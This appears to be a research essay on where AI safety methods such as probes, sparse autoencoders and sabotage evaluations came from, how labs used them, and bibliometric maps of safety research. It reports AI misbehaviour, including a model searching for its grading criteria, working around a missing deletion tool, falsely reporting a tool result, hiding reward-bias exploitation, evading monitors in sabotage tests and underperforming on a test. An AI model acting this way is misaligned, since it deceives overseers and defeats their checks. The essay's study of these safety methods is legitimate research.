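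That history fits the main defense of the method, that it helps people discover things they weren't looking for. Researchers can train a probe only after deciding what it should detect. Google DeepMind accepts this argument and credits sparse autoencoders with helping researchers find hidden goals and forward planning inside models. It advises using them when researchers don't know what to look for, and building a suitable dataset when they do.

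The strongest evidence for the reply comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the company regularly sampled the model's work and measured the activity of features it had linked to deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and similar concepts. It flagged samples in which a feature was unusually active, used Claude to group them and discard the benign ones, and had people review the most worrying groups.

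In one flagged episode, the model searched a file system for the criteria for scoring it. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The workaround completed the task, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. Anthropic says that it "sometimes mitigated training issues" that this monitoring revealed, which puts sparse autoencoders in the top grade. The company does not say how many issues it fixed, how serious they were, or whether a language model reading the same transcripts would have found them.

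According to the same card, Anthropic tried to explain why training had made some kinds of overeager behaviour more common, but struggled to attribute the change to particular features. In some cases, it had more success simply searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the behaviour.

Features can also raise false alarms. While testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which suggested a lie. The researchers then traced which features had influenced the answer and found that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this result had outweighed the tool's output. Automated tests of the model's behaviour had already found the false reports. The features only suggested that the model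 might be lying, and the researchers needed another method to check.

Defenders also argue that the researchers' skills carried over to more useful projects. Neel Nanda, for example, also co-wrote the paper on Gemini's probes. Google DeepMind argues that interpretability researchers were best suited to the Sonnet 4.5 steering work because they were used to working with activations, even though the work did not aim to understand the model. This is plausible, and it means that an audit of methods alone will undercount the benefits. But it only weakly supports sparse autoencoders in particular, because two years of work on probes would have taught many of the same skills.

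### Natural language autoencoders and the malformed data

A natural language autoencoder is meant to describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives the activations at one token, h, and writes a short description of them. The *reconstructor* receives only that description and produces an estimate of the original activations, ĥ. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Leaving something important out of the description should make the reconstruction worse, so training should favour descriptions that include it.

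The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activations and 1 if it recovers them perfectly. Before the main training, they teach both halves to work with summaries of text, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8. Descriptions can score well without being true, and many contain false details. On a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes that recur across several tokens more than any single claim.

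The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the model reached the word "vodka", and the reply was still in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in examples with replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

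Since the model seemed to infer the user's native language from very little evidence, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data: someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the replies untranslated. They later found matching data. The result is impressive because the method suggested a specific and unusual cause that the researchers could check without using the method.

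It still gets only the middle grade, because the paper doesn't record whether anyone removed the data or whether doing so fixed the problem. The Opus 4.6 system card, from three months earlier, describes the language switching but not the malformed data. An auditor could also miss the connection between the two documents. In the card, Anthropic attributes the work to "activation oracles" that write free-form descriptions and promises to explain their training later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute what appears to be the same analysis to natural language autoencoders, a name that doesn't appear in the card.

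The method originated partly inside Anthropic and partly outside it. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented it while in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports researchers entering AI safety. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something similar in 2023, and Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related design. The Anthropic team ran some of its experiments on Google's Gemma 3 and adjusted the training after seeing an unusual pattern of errors there.

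### Research that began with a problem

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues, tested whether auditors could discover that a model had a secret aim. No available model was suitable, so the researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fake Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of those biases, for example by adding chocolate to a recipe where it didn't belong, and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams who didn't know the aim then tried to find it.

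Anthropic has since borrowed from the exercise, using a technique like one in that paper on Opus 4.6 by having the model write the user's next message. After the false report about the arithmetic tool, the model wrote messages such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?", which suggested that it had registered the mistake. The exercise therefore gets a grade of "run".

It has probably mattered more as a test for other tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents various combinations of tools and asked them to find the cause of the model's behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any combination. The researchers had adjusted the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which may have helped the natural language autoencoder a little.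 When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the fake study, they often found the study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave them no benefit.

SHADE-Arena, a 2025 test by Kutasov and colleagues, also began with a question about risk, namely whether a model can complete a harmful side task without making a monitoring model suspicious. When Opus 4.6 could reason at length before acting, it succeeded 18% of the time, significantly more often than earlier models. In a different setting, where the monitor could not see its reasoning, it succeeded 46% of the time, about the same as its predecessor. Anthropic relied on this test when it judged that the risk of successful sabotage had not increased.

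Research that starts from an important problem may not produce a useful answer. In 2024, Mallen and colleagues designed a test of whether a model can misbehave so rarely, and at such well-chosen moments, that nobody catches it. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 performed so far below its real ability on this test that the result was hard to trust, and the company had no replacement ready.

### How much credit public tools deserve

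None of the companies could have used a downloaded sparse autoencoder for this work, because an autoencoder trained on a Gemma model, such as those in Gemma Scope, can't be used to interpret Claude's activations. Anthropic trained its own autoencoders on Claude, and Google DeepMind trained its probes on Gemini. If credit went only to tools that a developer ran on its frontier model, the public collections would get no credit.

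That standard is too strict, because ideas can be reused on a new model even when trained tools can't. Kramár and colleagues built on probe designs that other researchers had published in 2025, including one that gives some tokens more weight than others and one that takes the highest average over a short window. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic used a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that exaggerates the differences between two versions of a model to make rare behaviour easier to see. This confirmed that the newer version was more likely to call a scenario a test. Anthropic also used an open dataset to find example texts for its autoencoder features.

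System cards can make the influence of outside research hard to trace. Anthropic credits Goodfire by name, but its account of the Sonnet 4.5 experiment cites no earlier work on steering, although researchers had been steering downloadable models such as GPT-2 XL since at least 2023. Counting citations would therefore understate the contribution of outside research in this case and overstate it for the borrowed prompts in Opus 4.6.

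Contributing an idea is also different from making it available sooner. Anthropic has the staff and computing power to develop sparse autoencoders whether or not anyone outside the company can download them. Public tools may have made a bigger difference to probes, where outside groups contributed designs that Google DeepMind improved, and to people who learned on open models before a company hired them. The documents don't provide a way to measure either effect. Company research also helps outside researchers, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and a set of natural language autoencoders for open-weight models.

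### The results

| Method or finding | Where it came from | Part played by shared tools | Use on a frontier model | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Academic research on language | Moderate: outside groups published designs | Screening Gemini prompts for cyberattacks | Changed a decision |
| Steering with Anthropic's own prompts | Open research, adapted in-house | Indirect | Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit and later ones | Run |
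| Steering with borrowed prompts | Outside study of an open-weight model | Strong | Claude Opus 4.6 audit | Run, with little effect |
| Exaggerating model differences | Goodfire | Unclear | Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit | Run |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse coding, scaled up by 2024 | Indirect | Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview | Changed a decision |
| Natural language autoencoders | Anthropic's fellowship programme | Some: experiments on Gemma | Claude Opus 4.6 audit | Run, with no recorded fix |
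| Hidden-goal exercise | Problem-driven | None evident | A related technique in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit | Run |
| SHADE-Arena | Problem-driven | None evident | Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage tests | Run |
| Test of rare misbehaviour | Problem-driven | None evident | Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage tests | Run, with no usable result |

Two of the six interpretability entries changed a decision and none of the three problem-driven ones did, but this is not evidence that tooling-driven research does better. Nine entries are far too few, and they were easy to find because developers had written about them. The grades also favour methods that find faults. A test such as SHADE-Arena can support a company's decision to go ahead without changing it, yet the company might be much worse off if it lost the test.

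The six interpretability entries also don't all belong at the tooling-driven end of the scale. Probes predate most of the shared tools, and Anthropic took up steering because its safety tests had stopped being informative. Sparse autoencoders best fit the critics' description, because researchers long judged them by measures that came with the method. They changed a decision at one company and lost priority at another. Both outcomes make sense if the method is good for finding surprises but not worth the effort for detecting problems that people can already name.

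Eight of the nine entries come from Anthropic, which publishes unusually long system cards, and the other comes from Google DeepMind. With no OpenAI document, the sample can't show what is normal across the industry. It also omits the cards Anthropic published for newer models in the second half of 2026. A second coder might disagree with some of the grades, particularly for the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where steering changed how Anthropic interpreted its tests but, as far as its account shows, not what it did next.

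The larger omission is the research that never reached a company document. Only forward tracing could show how often work on sparse autoencoders gets used. Two well-documented uses from 20 papers would be a much higher rate than two from 500.

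## What maps of published papers show about attention

An auditor measuring how often a kind of research gets used first needs to know how much of it there is. A *bibliometric map*, a count of papers by topic, method, author or citation, can supply that figure. It can also help test the attention claim, that tools changed what researchers worked on. Three maps of AI safety appeared in 2026. Two count conference papers, and interpretability is the largest area in both. The third is a history of events in the field that compares published attention with recorded grants. The maps show where attention went, but they can't show what drew it there because none of them records which tools the papers used.

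### Building a map

To make a map, researchers first choose a corpus, the set of papers to count. They then pick out the safety papers with a classifier, which may be a list of keywords, a language model that reads each abstract, or both. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, had a language model judge the matches, and kept 6,442. Next, researchers define categories, assign each paper to one, and count the papers in each. They usually report shares of all accepted papers, so that growth in the conferences doesn't look like growth in the topic. Finally, they compare a sample of the labels with those of a second classifier or a person.

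Each step can change the result by a large factor. The search for the event history at first included the bare word "interpretability", which matched much of general machine learning, and dropping it cut the count severalfold. The choice of corpus and definition can matter even more. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers released about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, using a broad definition that included algorithmic fairness and data poisoning. One of the 2026 maps has only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022, because it covers three conferences and defines safety narrowly.

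### Two counts of conference papers

That narrower map covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the main machine-learning conferences (ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025). A language model used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class and sorted them into 17 areas. Safety papers rose from nine in 2019 (0.3% of those accepted) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS.

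*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examines whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro found that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. They started with 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model screened every abstract and kept 3,172 possible safety papers. A second version of the model, with longer instructions, kept the 2,182 in which safety was a main goal.

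| Area | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on work that people struggle to check) | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
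| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave, for study) | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| All safety papers, including smaller areas | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Silva and Oduro also recorded methods, which are closer to tools than topics are. They found that 37.6% of safety papers analysed model internals, which most researchers can do only with open-weight models. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that researchers in its sample who used closed models did almost nothing but prompt them. Open models therefore made much of the work on internals feasible, but that doesn't show that researchers chose this work because open models were available.

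The checks on these labels were uneven. Silva and Oduro had a model from another family relabel samples of the papers. Chance-corrected agreement was high on which papers to keep for the second stage (κ = 0.89) and on each paper's broad area (0.83), but only moderate on whether the concern with safety or ethics was central enough to count (0.46). One of the two researchers then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96. For the three-conference map, the team published the model's reasoning for every safety paper, which lets readers dispute individual cases but doesn't give an error rate.

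Very few of the papers counted are about control or model organisms, but conference counts leave out preprints, workshop papers, blog posts and company reports, where much of this research appears. The event history lists several prominent model-organism studies from Anthropic and Apollo Research in 2024 and 2025 alone. Databases have similar gaps. Strauss, Moure and colleagues report in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that OpenAlex, a large open index of research, contained no Anthropic papers, so they had to collect those papers from the company's website.

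The three-conference map also records connections to safety organisations and funders, based on a search of the papers' full texts. The search found a connection for about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers, but for only 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth came from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. This affects the counterfactual because a university group that took up interpretability after years of work on image recognition may never have considered working on control. If it would otherwise have stayed with image recognition, its papers took no effort away from harder safety problems.

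### Why the maps disagree about 2020

In the three-conference map, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In the ten-conference map, "interpretability and understanding", a group that also includes a few papers on monitoring, made up 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 and 32.5% in 2025. Depending on which map they saw, a reader could conclude that interpretability had risen to the top or that it had been losing ground since 2020.

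A difference in definitions probably explains most of this. Adversarial robustness research studies inputs altered to make a model fail, such as a photograph changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Silva and Oduro count this work as safety when the target is a language model or an agent, but put it in a separate reliability class when the target is a narrow vision model. Much of the robustness research in 2020 was about images, so this rule excluded many papers that could have outnumbered those on interpretability. They count interpretability research as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even if it studies toy models.

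Silva and Oduro showed how much such rules matter by comparing their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who define safety more broadly. Of 1,882 papers in both corpora that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro gave only 27.3% the same label. They classed another 31.0% as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning.

The choice of conferences may have widened the gap, since three of the ten specialise in language processing and presumably publish little about image classifiers. The samples were also small. The 55.9% is 19 of 34 papers, and moving three of those 19 to another category would lower it by nine percentage points. Silva and Oduro mark the shares for years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. The three-conference map has only 26 safety papers from 2020 and 105 from 2020 to 2022.

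More recent figures are more reliable. Silva and Oduro's totals imply that interpretability and understanding made up about 40% of the 900 safety papers from 2020 to 2024, but 32.5% of the 1,282 from 2025. The number of interpretability and understanding papers still grew, from 19 in 2020 to about 417 in 2025. The falling share is mild evidence against the idea that interpretability tools have drawn a growing part of the field. It is weaker evidence about tools in general, because red-teaming and alignment training also grew quickly, and ready-made attack suites and datasets can make those areas easy to enter too.

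### How concentrated is the field?

A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, adds up the squared shares of all the areas:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₇²

Here s₁ is the first area's share of the papers, s₂ the second's, and so on. H is also the chance that two papers, each drawn at random from the full set, are about the same area. In the three-conference map, interpretability contributes 0.282², or about 0.080. Alignment training adds 0.039, adversarial robustness 0.016, red-teaming 0.015, and the other 13 areas together 0.014, for a total of about 0.16. Dividing 1 by H gives about six, the number of equal-sized areas that would be just as concentrated. If the papers were spread evenly over all 17 areas, H would be 0.059. For the 19 areas of the ten-conference map, H is 0.20, equivalent to about five equal-sized areas.

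Safety publishing is therefore fairly concentrated, but much of it covers topics other than interpretability. The equal-area figure depends on how the maps divide the field. Merging adversarial robustness with red-teaming, which both involve attacking models, would reduce the three-conference figure from six equal areas to five. Splitting interpretability into three equal parts instead would raise it from six to nine.

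The index also has no correct value. H could be the same whether researchers had identified the six most valuable problems and split up to work on them or had followed six popular software packages. A rise in H soon after a tool's release would be more informative than any single value, provided the categories stayed the same.

### Attention and grants

The event history records 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of organisations, publications and grants, along with yearly counts of preprints for 23 research directions. It measures the gap between attention and money with a ratio:

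gap = papers in the area / (grants to the area × average papers per grant dollar across the field)

A value of 1 means that an area has as many papers as its grants would predict. For interpretability the value is about 37, the highest of any direction. Its recorded grants came to only $1.04 million, out of about $764 million for the whole field, while its preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. (The match with the 657 interpretability papers in the three-conference map is a coincidence.)

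Most of the cost of interpretability doesn't appear in the grant records, because companies pay their own interpretability teams and universities pay staff and students. The ratio also excludes venture capital, including $50 million for the interpretability company Goodfire. About $84 million of the grants had no specific safety direction, and if $10 million of that had supported interpretability, the ratio would fall from 37 to about 3.5. The direction of the gap may well be right, and critics of tooling-driven research might expect it, since free models and libraries let people write papers without a grant. But the size of the gap mostly reflects how little of the funding is labeled by research direction.

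### What paper and citation counts miss

Paper counts weight every item equally, a weakness they share with the event counts in the older audits. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 would count as one paper at most, the same as a student's summer project. Successful safety research can also disappear from the count once it becomes standard practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was once a safety topic and is now a standard way to build chatbots. In the event history, preprints on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and a classifier could reasonably put many of them under general machine learning.

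Citations are also a distorted guide to value. Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship partly because citations are a noisy signal of how other researchers received a work. Strauss and colleagues compared research on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The companies' papers averaged about 78 citations and the universities' about 22. Better research may explain some of that difference, but famous names and widely used models probably explain some of it too.

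Citations are an especially poor way to judge tooling-driven research, because people cite the tools they use. A popular library can get thousands of citations from papers that turn out to be useless.

### Linking papers to tools

The maps lack a record of which tools each paper used. Abstracts often leave this out, but methods sections usually include it. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), which repeats an earlier interpretability study, names its models in the text (GPT-2 Small, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and the library that supplied them, TransformerLens. Searching full texts could therefore recover much of the record, starting from a list of models, libraries and datasets with their alternative names and release dates.

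The difficult part is distinguishing papers that used a tool from papers that only mention it. *ChatPD* (2025), which describes a system for finding the datasets used in papers, reports that simple matching often picks up datasets that a paper only refers to. Suppose that 200 of 2,000 papers used a certain library. If a search finds 180 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,800, it will count 270 papers, a third of which didn't use the library. The error also grows as the library becomes better known and more papers mention it in passing, which could look like a surge in use.

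Other fields have partly solved this problem. *How to build an Open Science Monitor based on publications?* (2025) describes a French system that scans full texts for mentions of software and data, and classifies each one by whether the researchers used, created or shared the item. *Making Software FAIR* (2025) warns that mentions of software are extremely sparse and that it is hard to tell when two names refer to the same program.

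The closest precedent for mapping AI safety papers is *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses a dictionary of model names and two language models to distinguish papers that use a model from those that only mention it. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using open-weight ones reached 44.0% in 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using open-weight models and accounted for 44.0% of the increase since 2023. A rise in a tool's use can therefore come partly from a change in who is publishing, which a simple count would miss.

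With tool use recorded, an analyst could compare each topic's share of papers before and after a tool's release. The comparison has to track the topic rather than the tool's users, because their number can only rise from zero. The categories would also have to be finer than "interpretability". Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a hand-curated list, has separate entries for sparse coding (44 papers), data attribution (12) and several other methods. If sparse coding's share jumped within a year of a tool's release while data attribution's stayed flat, the tool would be a plausible cause, though establishing that would take a natural experiment.

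Searching the text of papers can't reveal researchers' motives. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that researchers often leave their choice of model unexamined. A paper can therefore name its tool in every section without explaining whether the researchers started with the tool or the question.

### How biologists studied the same problem

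Biologists have already linked research attention to the available tools. In 2011, Aled Edwards and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment that research on human proteins still followed old habits. More than 75% of it focused on the 10% of proteins that were known before scientists mapped the human genome, according to BioWorld's *Risk-averse funding, lack of tools slow research progress*.

In the companion paper, *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011), Isserlin, Bader and colleagues counted publications on each of the 518 human kinases, a family of enzymes that includes many drug targets. Before 2002, 84% of the publications were about the 50 most popular kinases. In 2009, seven years after researchers published the full list of kinases, 74% were still about the same 50.

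Isserlin and colleagues tested whether tools mattered by studying the 48 nuclear receptors, proteins that switch genes on or off in response to signals such as hormones. Scientists discovered about 30 of them in the mid-1990s, without knowing what they did. Companies then searched across the whole family for chemical probes, which are molecules that activate or block a particular protein, and found them for only some receptors. By 2009, the 19 most-studied receptors all had high-quality probes that anyone could buy, compared with two of the other 29. Attention to a receptor also tended to rise after its probe came out.

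The timing and the broad search make this stronger evidence than a simple correlation, because the companies weren't making probes only for receptors that were already popular. It still isn't conclusive, because some of the 19, such as the oestrogen receptor, were famous long before the 1990s, and receptors that chemists can easily target may also be more useful for medicine. Isserlin and colleagues accept that they can't separate causation from correlation. They also found that genetic links to disease often prompted the first interest in a protein, even though tools seemed to matter more in the long run. Their results also show the problem with citations, since only two of the 12 most-cited papers on nuclear receptors reported a new probe, while the other ten used one.

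In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) gathered 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and the amount of its protein in cells, and trained a model to predict how many papers had been published about it. For genes left out of the training data, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model using only 15 features reached 0.61, and scientists had suspected all 15 of affecting how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods.

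Stoeger and colleagues then compared attention with two signs of a gene's importance that don't depend on how many papers cover it. One is whether scans of the whole genome link the gene to a disease or other trait. The other is whether people rarely carry broken copies of it, which suggests that the body needs it. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied ones to show these signs, but they received about 13 times as much attention. A similar model predicted US government funding for each gene with a correlation of 0.70, and adding 3,176 features about known links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73.

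This is good evidence that ease of study influences attention, but the comparison of 13 with three to five is inexact. A gene either shows a sign of importance or doesn't, while the value of studying it could vary a thousandfold, so the two ratios measure different things. Sensitivity to mutation is also used both as a predictor of attention and as a sign of importance.

Reagents can result from attention to a topic as well as attract it. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) tested 45 proposed reasons why biologists highlight some genes and ignore others. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a public repository stocked a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with the gene. They suspect this may be because laboratories make plasmids for genes they already study. Similarly, a new library for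 sparse autoencoders may be a sign that the method is already popular.

Richardson and colleagues also found a reason to distrust maps that rely on abstracts. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a change in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them, mostly well-studied ones. Both counts of AI safety papers used titles and abstracts to assign topics, so they could miss less fashionable work reported only in the body of a paper.

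### What could measure importance in AI safety?

Genome-wide scans are useful because they examine every gene by the same method, whether or not anyone has studied it. Richardson and colleagues report that these scans still tend to pick out genes that are already well known. AI safety has no comparable scan of all the ways a model could cause harm.

One possible standard of importance is the set of risks that AI companies name in their safety frameworks, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. By this standard, published research looks badly out of balance. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, or 1.3%, on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk combined. The three-conference map has 101 papers, or 4.3%, in the same four areas. But these figures understate the effort, because the categories mix methods with problems.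 A paper that uses probes to catch a model lying may be counted under interpretability instead of deception. Comparing attention with importance would require labeling each paper by both its method and the risk it addresses.

Silva and Oduro also dispute the companies' list, which mostly leaves out discrimination and other harms people already suffer. Strauss and colleagues, guided by evidence of such harms, including lawsuits, found that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with topics such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial uses, and copyright. Lawsuits and incident reports depend less on researchers' tastes than a company's framework does, but they can't capture a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

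Experts could rank future risks as well as present ones. But many of them learned the field through the tools whose influence is in question, and they may consider a problem important because they know how to work on it. An organiser could reduce this bias by including people from other fields and collecting the rankings before anyone sees the paper counts.

Another option is to list every serious failure that outside testers report in frontier models in a given year, classify each by risk, and then count the papers on each risk. This would base each risk's importance on how real systems behave. However, testers find the failures that their tools can detect, so the evaluations could introduce the same bias.

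## Why the evidence is scarce and comparisons mislead

Paper counts and system card extracts cover only what people chose to publish. To test the claim that the alternative would have done worse, an auditor also needs to know why researchers chose their questions and what persuaded a company to adopt a method, and people rarely write down either. Even complete records could mislead, because tooling-driven and problem-driven projects differ in ways that can make the weaker approach look stronger.

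### What companies and researchers leave out

AI companies describe their safety tests at length but say much less about what the results changed. Anthropic, for example, hasn't said how many training problems its sparse autoencoders helped to fix. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that outsiders could verify or falsify. Auditors therefore have to rely on passing remarks.

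Giving outsiders more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks in the second half of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

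Seeing the evidence didn't settle what had caused the speed-up either. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the data. Tracing a safeguard to the research behind it is a similar problem with worse data. METR's records included attributions of progress to specific staff, according to a list the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). The system cards contain no comparably systematic record of where safety methods came from.

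Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. In early 2026, METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. Knowing where a monitoring method came from would probably help competitors less than knowing how a company trains its models, so an audit of origins might also face lighter redaction. The audit would still need private records, because public ones can mislead. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated how much progress was accelerating.

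The evidence is also limited because the field is young. About 43% of the safety papers in the three-conference map date from 2026, and nobody can yet know what most of those will lead to.

Failures are also underreported. Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, but a company that tries a method for a month and drops it has little reason to tell anyone. Suppose companies try 100 methods and 20 work. If they report 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, readers will see 16 successes and eight failures, so the success rate will appear to be 67% instead of 20%. This probably inflates the apparent success rate of tooling-driven research more than that of long research programmes, because a quick experiment with a downloaded tool can fail without anyone noticing, while people tend to notice when a programme fails after several years.

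Few researchers record why they chose a question, though a sentence written at the start of a project would be better evidence than an interview three years later. Self-reports can be unreliable even about current work. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size and framing, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. If engineers struggle to judge how much a tool they use every day helps them, they will probably also struggle to remember whether a 2023 paper changed their plans.

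### What evaluators inside the companies could learn

In late 2026, a few outsiders gained access to some of the records an auditor would want. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The study of Anthropic's acceleration had begun earlier, under separate terms.

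OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assignment, the assessors can use model checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study in which six people examine whether models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them.

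None of these assignments includes tracing where a safety practice came from. But evaluators with inside access can learn how well a practice works, which matters for estimating its benefit. In October, for example, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

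They may also learn what changed a decision. Apollo Research will see records of interventions in training, which could show whether a worrying test result came before a change. Transluce and OpenAI plan another assessment in early 2027 that would cover how evaluation results inform release decisions. An auditor could use that information to distinguish more reliably between methods that changed what a company did and methods it only ran. But the auditor still wouldn't know who first proposed an evaluation, or why.

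OpenAI's terms would make that difficult to find out. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish information from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. These limits would hinder an audit of why a method was adopted more than a test of a model, because evaluators can repeat a test, while the reasons for adopting a method may exist only in old messages and people's memories. OpenAI says assessors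 can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Evaluators with full access would still face a large volume of material. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An auditor searching years of messages for the origin of a safeguard would face the same problem.

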